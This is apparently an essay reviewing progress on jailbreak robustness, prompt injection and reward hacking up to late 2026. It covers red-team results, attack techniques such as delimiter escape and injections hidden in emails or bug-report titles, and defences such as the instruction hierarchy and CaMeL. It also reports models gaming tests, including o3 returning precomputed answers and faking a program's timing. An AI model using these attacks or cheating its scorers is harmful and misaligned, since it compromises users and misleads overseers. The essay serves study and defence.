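AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* described the jailbreak as "now addressed". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* more exactly called the repair a single filter tuned to block one technique. The repair was therefore an exploit fix, and it was quick and successful. Anyone who predicted on 12 June that Anthropic would close the bypass within the month was right. The filter, a classifier, probably also stops some rewordings of the attack, because Anthropic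 trained it on a kind of behaviour rather than one fixed text.

Fixing the whole class would have meant stopping every way of getting Fable 5 to do the hacking work it is meant to refuse, including ways nobody had found. Anthropic did not claim to have done this. It wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and that it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some harmful ones. No one had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. When the model returned, Anthropic started a programme for outsiders to report new jailbreaks, which suggests it did not think the June repair had ended the problem.

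### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that matter only as information, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

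- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

If the first score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise but not lower. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days would get the lowest rating.

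Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. Scoring this way helps decide which report needs attention first, but it also means that a jailbreak can become less severe with no improvement in the defence, because other companies' models have caught up. A forecast that "no serious jailbreak of this model will remain by 2028" could come true that way.

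### From ten minutes to several weeks

The best evidence of progress is that attacks take longer. Davies's team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which looks for universal jailbreaks, took ten minutes to break one model and seven hours to break a later one. Davies notes that the team already knew the ten-minute attack from public sources, so the comparison is between reusing an old attack and finding a new one. He calls hours of work a "pretty rough" measure. The figures come from one team, which was also getting better at its job, so they may understate how hard the later model was to break.

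The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies by type of request. Bypassing one system's safeguards took about five hours for requests about biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company can therefore truthfully report strong results for biology while users quickly get other harmful content from the same model.

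FAR AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used money as its measure instead. It combined 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and disguised text, into 1,500 jailbreaks. A computer picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The jailbreaks were tested on requests for help with attacks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

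| Model, July 2026 | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 worked as universal jailbreaks, though the expert had not tailored them to any model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR AI's summary, says that other companies already use defences against every kind of attack that succeeded. Of the two versions of Grok that FAR AI tested, the newer one improved only in biology, where the number of the expert's attacks that were universal fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer version did about as badly or worse.

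The two zeros are impressive but don't rule out many working attacks. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. When checked against human judgement, the automated graders also missed about 24% of real successes on individual requests, while wrongly counting only 2.3% of failures as successes.

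Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to a model's refusals and are the most likely to beat a strong defence. All of their attacks were fixed in advance. They tested only ordinary chat, not agents that use tools, and excluded open-weight models. For these reasons, they call the test a minimum standard.

The result also depends on how "universal" is defined. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, an attack that got answers to seven of the eight questions did not count as universal, but that share would exceed FAR AI's 75% threshold. "No universal jailbreak" may therefore mean different things in different companies' reports.

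Gleave says that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but needs weeks. The times of ten minutes, seven hours and several weeks come from different teams and tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but all of the evidence suggests that attacks on the best-defended models now take much more effort. This has persuaded Gleave, who spent most of a decade in the field convinced that robustness was unsolvable, that defenders now have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many messages. Such an attack works only if the model understands the harmful aim and keeps working towards it for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor.

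The argument is persuasive when someone needs to be guided through making a weapon. It applies less well to requests with both good and bad uses, where a short, innocent-looking exchange may be enough. Amazon's bypass was of this kind. Refusing such requests also hurts defenders. Gleave says that when OpenAI investigated a break-in by one of its test agents, it had to use an open-weight model because closed models refused to help with the analysis.

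### Smarter models or more work?

If attacks are getting harder because models are getting smarter, jailbreaks may fade away without anyone doing much about them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, provide the best evidence for this view. They had AI models attack other AI models in more than 600 pairings, with up to 25 tries per request, and compared the success rates with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Their typical curve is

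$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = 1.73\,\big(\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big) - 0.79,$$

where s is the attack success rate, a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). To forecast how human attackers will do, Panfilov and colleagues assume that a person scores 89.8%. The formula then gives the person a 64% success rate against a model that scores 80%, 31% against an equal, 11% against a model that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. They conclude that any attacker whose ability stays fixed will lose ground as models improve. Some forecasters go further and expect AI systems to become impossible to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues note that these forecasters offer no empirical evidence, but see two trends pointing the same way for human-like attacks: safeguards are getting stronger, and models are getting smarter.

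Davies disagrees about the cause. He attributes the progress to companies' targeted spending on classifiers and extra training. He has seen little sign that smarter models resist attacks because they understand what the attacker is trying to do, which people thought possible when he started. In a competition that his institute ran with Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a science exam explained about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, the exam score explained 83% after they excluded four models that didn't fit.

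These figures conflict less than they appear to, because Panfilov and colleagues tested everything from tiny models to the best of early 2025, and ability is bound to matter over such a wide range. Leading models all score well, so they differ less in ability, and differences in effort matter more. The four outliers also support Davies. They were early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training. Later, more capable Llama models lost this advantage.

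The strongest evidence for Davies's view comes from comparisons within a single model. FAR AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 on pathogens but many on explosives. Exam scores can't explain the difference, because the model is equally intelligent on both topics. The difference makes sense if the developer worked on biology first, which Gleave says most companies did, partly because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it.

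More capable models may still help defenders if developers use them for that purpose. Sharma and colleagues found that larger models make more robust classifiers, and a model that reasons before answering gives monitors more to read. But attackers benefit too. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, better models were also better at jailbreaking others, and anyone can download a capable open-weight model and remove its safety training. Real attackers also improve, unlike the one in the forecast. Davies expects their methods to keep getting more sophisticated, and said in December 2025 that the field was "a long way from cracking it".

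### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Amodei announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. This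 is close to Davies's view, and Anthropic would have less reason to wait if it expected smarter models to protect themselves.

Four months earlier, Anthropic's model had been one of the two that withstood FAR AI's attacks. A more capable model gives more help to anyone who gets past its filters, so filters that were adequate for Fable 5 may be inadequate for its successors, even if they are just as hard to beat. The pause therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's filters have become worse.

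Better filters at Anthropic would also not protect models that people run on their own computers. Gleave says FAR AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He expects that most of the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models if every American company matched the best current safeguards.

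## Prompt injection, 2022 to 2026

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has to send the attack through an account, so the company can screen it, refuse it or ban the user. An attacker using prompt injection doesn't need an account, because emailing someone whose AI agent reads their inbox may be enough. A safety classifier that looks for dangerous requests may miss the attack, because a request to forward a document can be harmless or disastrous depending on who made it.

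### One stream of text

Willison named the attack in September 2022 after SQL injection, and the comparison suggests that a similar fix might work. SQL injection is possible when a website pastes what a visitor typed, such as a name, straight into a database command. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database fixes the command's meaning without using the name, so it can only compare the name with its records and, as David C puts it, can never interpret it as an instruction.

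A language model has no separate channel for data such as a name or an email. Software converts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into tokens and joins them into a single list, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can add markers to show where the email begins and ends, but these markers are also tokens in the list, and training determines how much influence they have.

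In 2022, a programmer known as Glyph pointed out that SQL injection comes from a mistake in syntax that programmers can correct, but "there's no formal syntax for AI like this". A database can store a name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret an email to summarise it. People also often want an agent to act on what it reads, such as by paying an attached bill or following the steps in a manual, and no rule of grammar separates those instructions from an attacker's.

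The history of SQL injection is also a reason to doubt that prompt injection will be fixed soon. According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. That took well over ten years even though SQL injection has a complete fix, which prompt injection doesn't yet have. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* covered an earlier warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but David C, writing for the same centre, now calls comparing the two dangerous because it leads programmers to expect an equivalent fix.

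### From delimiters to a hierarchy

On 3 May 2022 the AI security company Preamble privately reported the vulnerability in GPT-3 to OpenAI. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes. Preamble published its account on 22 September, ten days after Willison named the attack.

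Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He still hoped that model providers would offer a clean separation between instructions and input, but he gave no date and wanted formal research to prove that it could work. He also pointed out that each new model version might reopen holes that a developer had closed by careful wording.

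Early advice from OpenAI was much more casual. In 2023 Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng presented a course "in partnership with OpenAI" that recommended marking the start and end of untrusted text with punctuation, called delimiters. They explained that the model then "kind of knows" which text to summarise. Delimiters stopped the attack in the course's example, but Willison (2023) got past them in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* without using any delimiters himself. He made the summary look finished and then set a new task.

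Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was far less confident. In a remark relayed by Marvin von Hagen and published by Willison (2023) on 25 May, he said that "a whole new paradigm would be needed to solve prompt injections 10/10 times". He added that language models might never be suitable for certain purposes, but he expected synthetic data (artificially generated training examples) to be a key part of preventing injections. These claims are consistent if "preventing" meant making attacks rarer. If so, he was largely right, since developers now train models on machine-generated attacks, and attack success rates have fallen, though not to zero everywhere.

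In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed something close to what Willison had hoped for. Their "instruction hierarchy" trains a model to give the developer's text priority over the user's, and the user's over anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. Markers identify the source of each piece of text. Unlike a parameterised query, the hierarchy is something the model has to learn, and may learn imperfectly.

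Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how imperfectly models distinguish between roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including user and tool, and trained a probe to identify the markers from the model's internal state. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

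They next took messages that people had written to chatbots and wrapped them in the markers for a tool's output. If the markers controlled the model's state, the probe should have classified almost all of these messages as "tool". Across four open-weight models, it gave "user" an average probability of 76–88% and "tool" no more than 20%. Text that sounds like a user's therefore puts the model in much the same state as text from a user.

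The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent send out a secret file while it summarised a web page. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the hidden command least like a user's, and 70% when it rated the command most like one. In chat tests, attacks that imitated the model's private reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after the researchers reworded the forged reasoning to remove the model's style without changing the argument.

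Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences depend on memorising known attacks, and that developers will be fixing them one by one until models can tell roles apart. The evidence for memorisation is good, but the probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the larger commercial models may separate roles better. Ye and colleagues list role separation as an open research problem and don't show that it is impossible. A solution could fix the whole class of attacks at once.

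### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve defences. Two of them, including the circuit breakers already described, were designed to stop jailbreaks, and the researchers tested the other ten on prompt injection. For most of the twelve, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

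For eight of the defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles things like email, calendars and travel bookings. They had one language model write an injection, ran it against the agent, and had a second model score the result from 1 to 10. The first model then used the score and the agent's output to write a better injection, and could make up to 800 attempts. The table shows seven of these defences, all on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

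| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
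| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of the Llama 3.3 model with extra training against injections. The fixed attack succeeded against it 5% of the time, and the adaptive attack 96% of the time. An attacker trained by trial and error succeeded every time against three of the remaining four defences: circuit breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. It succeeded 98% of the time against the fourth, RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds a protective prompt.

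Spotlighting, a more careful version of the delimiters in the 2023 course, gave almost no protection on this model. PIGuard mitigated the attacks, raising the median number of attempts before a first success from 13 to 46, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence, so anyone relying on that test would have wrongly thought the problem solved. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without an added defence. In a separate competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people collectively broke all 29 of the scenarios that the automated attacker also tried. The automated attacker broke 69% of them.

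Unlike someone emailing a stranger's assistant, these attackers could see what the agent did, and in some cases the filter's confidence score, and could try again hundreds of times. But an attacker can practise on a copy of the same product and send the victim only an attack that worked. The figures are better evidence of whether a determined attacker can beat a defence than of how often the defence fails in everyday use.

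### "Unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

Official statements in December 2025 were consistent with these results. On 8 December David C wrote that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection. He advised developers to treat a language model as "inherently confusable", to limit what it can do, and not to use one if they can't accept the remaining risk.

Two weeks later OpenAI said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. It expected to work on the problem for years but was optimistic about reducing the risk. It wanted users eventually to trust its browser agent as they would a competent, "security-aware colleague or friend". The security researcher Charlie Eriksen doubted that automated testing would change the underlying problem without clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions count (quoted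 in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Fortune).

Altman had expressed the same doubt as OpenAI's statement within weeks of Willison's criticism of the 2023 course, so the statement is less of a retreat from that course than it looks. Willison's position changed more, as he stopped waiting for providers to separate instructions from data and put his hopes in safeguards outside the model. In June 2026, he wrote that providers' training did appear to make attacks much harder, after about 2,000 people had failed in 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret. He added that he still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

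Anthropic has become more optimistic. In late 2025 it reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against its browser agent only 1% of the time. *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* (PYMNTS) described this as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. By summer 2026 Anthropic's Cat Wu was saying of the coding agent Claude Code that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". But that June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

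### What developers measured in 2026

System cards (the reports developers publish about new models) and related tests give some support to Wu's optimism. The attack success rates below come from different tests, so they are not a ranking.

| Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
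| Claude Opus 4.6, February | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browsing | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in content | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in content | 2.87% |

In the figures VentureBeat reported, Opus 4.6 was apparently immune when writing code but easy to hijack when operating a screen. The zero for coding may partly reflect a weak attack. In the tests described earlier, attackers broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios on the newer Opus 5, which is unlikely to have been the less robust model.

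The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. If attacks fail in all of *n* randomly chosen scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 129 scenarios this is 2.3%. The real uncertainty is greater because attackers don't choose scenarios at random. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser extension, in four different ways in the days before the release of Opus 5.

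OpenAI's figures have improved less. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that "direct" attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. But by "direct" OpenAI means a user's own attempts to override higher-priority instructions, which are closer to jailbreaks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol had 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to instructions hidden in content.

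The boldest claim concerns Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action before the agent takes it. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. By the formula above, about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Less than three weeks after Willison wrote about this result, he described an attack on auto mode by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked about 80% of the time. In Rehberger's attack, the agent ran ordinary-looking code that loaded the attacker's file. This wasn't strictly a prompt injection, because the agent didn't follow hidden instructions. Anthropic's claim about injections may therefore still be true, even though an attack like this can take over a user's computer.

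Collecting more attacks for training doesn't guarantee progress. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November that training on more injections had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. The whole class of attack also remains hard to fix, as Microsoft's experience with Word shows. The researcher Håkon Måløy found that instructions hidden in a document could make Word's AI assistant copy them into new documents, which then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, but Willison noted that it still had no mitigation covering the full class.

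### CaMeL: limiting what an injection can do

A developer can also assume that some injections will work and design the system to limit the damage. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in March 2025, is a prominent example. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first mitigation he had seen that claimed to offer strong guarantees. He acknowledged that he was pleased partly because it builds on his own 2023 design.

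Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. CaMeL gives the request to a planning model, which never sees the email. This model writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it. A second, quarantined model then reads the email and returns an address, but it can't use any tools. An injection in the email can't add a step, because the planning model has already written the program.

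Willison's design went no further, so an attacker who couldn't add a step could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each piece of data came from. Because the address came from an email, CaMeL treats it as untrusted, and a policy can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to an unknown address.

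If the interpreter and the policies are correct, an attacker can't use even a well-worded injection to take an action or send data in a way the policies forbid. *The Attacker Moves Second* left CaMeL out because attacks on it were bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios. CaMeL therefore comes close to a class fix for hijacked actions. But it doesn't guarantee that the content is true, so the owner of the bad hotel could still get the quarantined model to write a glowing summary, and the job applicant could still get a high score.

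Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with these checks off, injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials in one category. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. Two attacks in another category also succeeded with the checks off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model had written a program that could call whichever tool the file named.

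*The LLMbda Calculus* compares four independent designs and finds that they all handle the same few cases poorly. In one, a user asks the agent to make whatever payment a document requests. Tracking where data came from can't settle whether the payment is legitimate, because the user has let the document determine the payment. This seems to be a limit of the whole approach rather than a bug in CaMeL.

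Estimates of how much CaMeL hurts an agent's performance vary widely. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and found that no attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, *ActGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced attack success from 51% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 35% to zero. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL increased the average time per task from 11 to 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

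All three papers propose rival defences, so their designers had a reason to look for CaMeL's weaknesses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of performance on AgentDojo comparatively modest. The choice of model and tasks probably explains much of the difference. The planning model has to plan every step without seeing the data, which is hard for a small model and sometimes impossible when the next step depends on what an email says.

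The CaMeL paper doesn't claim to solve prompt injection. It notes that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who get too many approval requests may start approving everything. Anthropic later studied 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code. It replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Asking the user is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent asks often.

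Extending CaMeL to other kinds of agent has produced mixed results. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a screen, by having the planning model write a program with branches before any model looks at the screen. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group. If one agent passes on an attacker's text from a database, the next agent's planning model can receive it as a trusted request. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL for agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though this is weak evidence about the full system.

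Other designs openly accept the loss of usefulness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes designs that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't stop an injection from making an answer wrong, and OpenAI recommends it only for people at higher risk.

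### The researchers' forecasts for 2025

A month after CaMeL appeared, Matthew Jagielski asked researchers at the ICLR conference for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected in 2025. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) lists 22 participants in the main poll, many of whom had built or broken the defences above. Some gave several answers. Jagielski warned that the question might not have a clear answer even in hindsight, so the scores below are a judgement based on public reports.

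| Expected in 2025 | People | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent produces malicious code | 12 | No headline case of serious damage; a close match followed in early 2026 |
| An agent leaks private data | 11 | Researchers demonstrated it, but no headline case of serious damage |
| Injections influence purchases or opinions widely | 5 | Too vague to score |
| An agent with access to money loses some | 3 | No headline case |
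| An attack on self-driving cars | 1 | No headline case; the forecast also covered 2026 |
| Prompt injection won't be that bad | 5 | Probably right |

The people who expected little harm made the most precise predictions. Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind predicted that no two major publications would report an injection "in the wild" by a third party. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University guessed that the damage would stay below $10 million. On 10 December 2025 Willison wrote of "the absence of any headline-grabbing examples" of injections causing real economic harm, which supports both forecasts.

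Nobody has published a total for the damage, however, so Zhang's guess is hard to check. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach involving prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If that average held in 2025, two such breaches would have proved Zhang wrong. But Cross doesn't identify the breaches behind the average, and many of their costs may have little to do with the injection.

Both sides could be right. Zhang held both views, expecting a coding agent to follow malicious instructions in a software project but people to give agents too little access for the damage to be large. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich thought criminals would have easier and more profitable options. Neither reason for optimism depended on a defence against the attacks. Harm can stay low because attackers have little to gain, as with altered road signs, but this protection weakens as people give agents access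 to more valuable things.

The malicious-code prediction came true soon after its deadline. In early 2026 the makers of Cline, a coding tool, were using an AI agent to sort bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an injection in a report's title could eventually expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. He told the company, which was slow to respond. An anonymous attacker then published an altered version. It installed an AI assistant that users hadn't asked for, but did nothing worse.

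Prompt injection attempts have since become more common. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point that found detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection. These reports don't show how much harm the attacks did, because detections measure only attempts.

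Jagielski could remember only one participant in the poll, Debenedetti, who mentioned defences. Jagielski inferred that the others didn't expect a complete solution in 2025, and none arrived. For 2026, Willison predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents, named after the space shuttle that NASA launched despite known risks because earlier flights had survived. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be wrong by the end of the year. His prediction could fail even if coding agents remain vulnerable, because it depends on what attackers do.

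## Reward hacking, from a boat race to coding agents

The damage from prompt injection depends partly on what attackers choose to do. Reward hacking needs no attacker, because training a model to raise a score can teach it to do so without doing the task.

### A boat that never finished the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes the best-known case. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

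Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent imitate people, asking people to rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games until it picked up a "common sense" idea of what a race is for. They thought even a very small amount of human feedback might have kept this boat from circling. These suggestions imply that better reward design would largely deal with the problem, but Clark and Amodei never explicitly predicted that. They gave no date, warned that each remedy might have flaws of its own, and wrote that solving these issues "will be complex".

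For the boat, better design does work. Google DeepMind (2020) traced the failure to reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to its goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best unless it is "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the developer gives each state s of the game a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, the agent earns

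$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′. A boat that circles back to where it started loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so a lap of the lagoon earns nothing. This is a class fix for going in circles, but the developer has to be able to write down what counts as progress. That is easy for a race and very hard for a good essay or a well-designed program.

Six months before the boat post, Amodei had co-written a paper that predicted the opposite. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem" and would probably become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. In one of its examples, an evolutionary program meant to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC.

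*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning the reward from human judgement. It called the gaming of such a reward "in principle solvable" by improving the learned model, but said that whether this would work in practice was arguably one of the biggest open questions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reported that human feedback avoided only the most obvious mistakes. Language models were already producing text that scored very well on the learned reward but badly with human raters.

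*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave a mathematical reason for pessimism. It calls a measured reward unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average of the true reward. If an agent can behave in any way at all, this holds only when the two rewards rank all behaviour identically or one of them is constant. Both averages are linear functions of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so in every other case some change in behaviour raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change.

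### Why training finds the cheat

Developers of language models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, links developers' recent trouble with reward hacking to this shift, particularly in software development, where a computer can score an attempt by running tests on the code.

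Some invented numbers show how a rare cheat can take over. A model has to fix a difficult bug, and it scores 1 if its code passes every test and 0 if not. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time. The model can also write code that recognises the tests and returns the answers they expect, without fixing anything, and this passes 90% of the time. Cheating is therefore worth 0.9 points on average and honest work 0.3. Suppose the model cheats in 1% of its attempts at first, and that in each round the developer trains it to imitate the attempts that passed. Every round triples the odds of cheating, so after n rounds they are

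$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^n.$$

Cheating rises from 1% of attempts to 3% after one round, 71% after five and 99% after eight.

The result depends on how hard the task is. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, honest work would score better than cheating, and the same training would slowly make cheating rarer. On this model, a more capable system should cheat less on tasks of a given difficulty, but may start cheating again when its developer gives it harder ones.

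Training plays the part that an outside attacker plays in the other cases. The developer pays for a huge number of attempts and reinforces whatever scores well. The search even adjusts to the defence, as an adaptive attack does, because a cheat that the developer blocks stops scoring while the others still pay. Nobody has to gain anything from the failure, so the lack of motive that has protected road signs offers no protection here. (Hallucination may have a similar cause, if tests reward lucky guesses.)

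Researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, but found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry the habit from one problem to the next. Another family, GPT-OSS, generalised the habit much more readily when the researchers trained it on examples.

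### Models that know they are cheating

In June 2025 the testing organisation METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which gives examples from several developers' models, most of them from OpenAI's o3. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost instantly.

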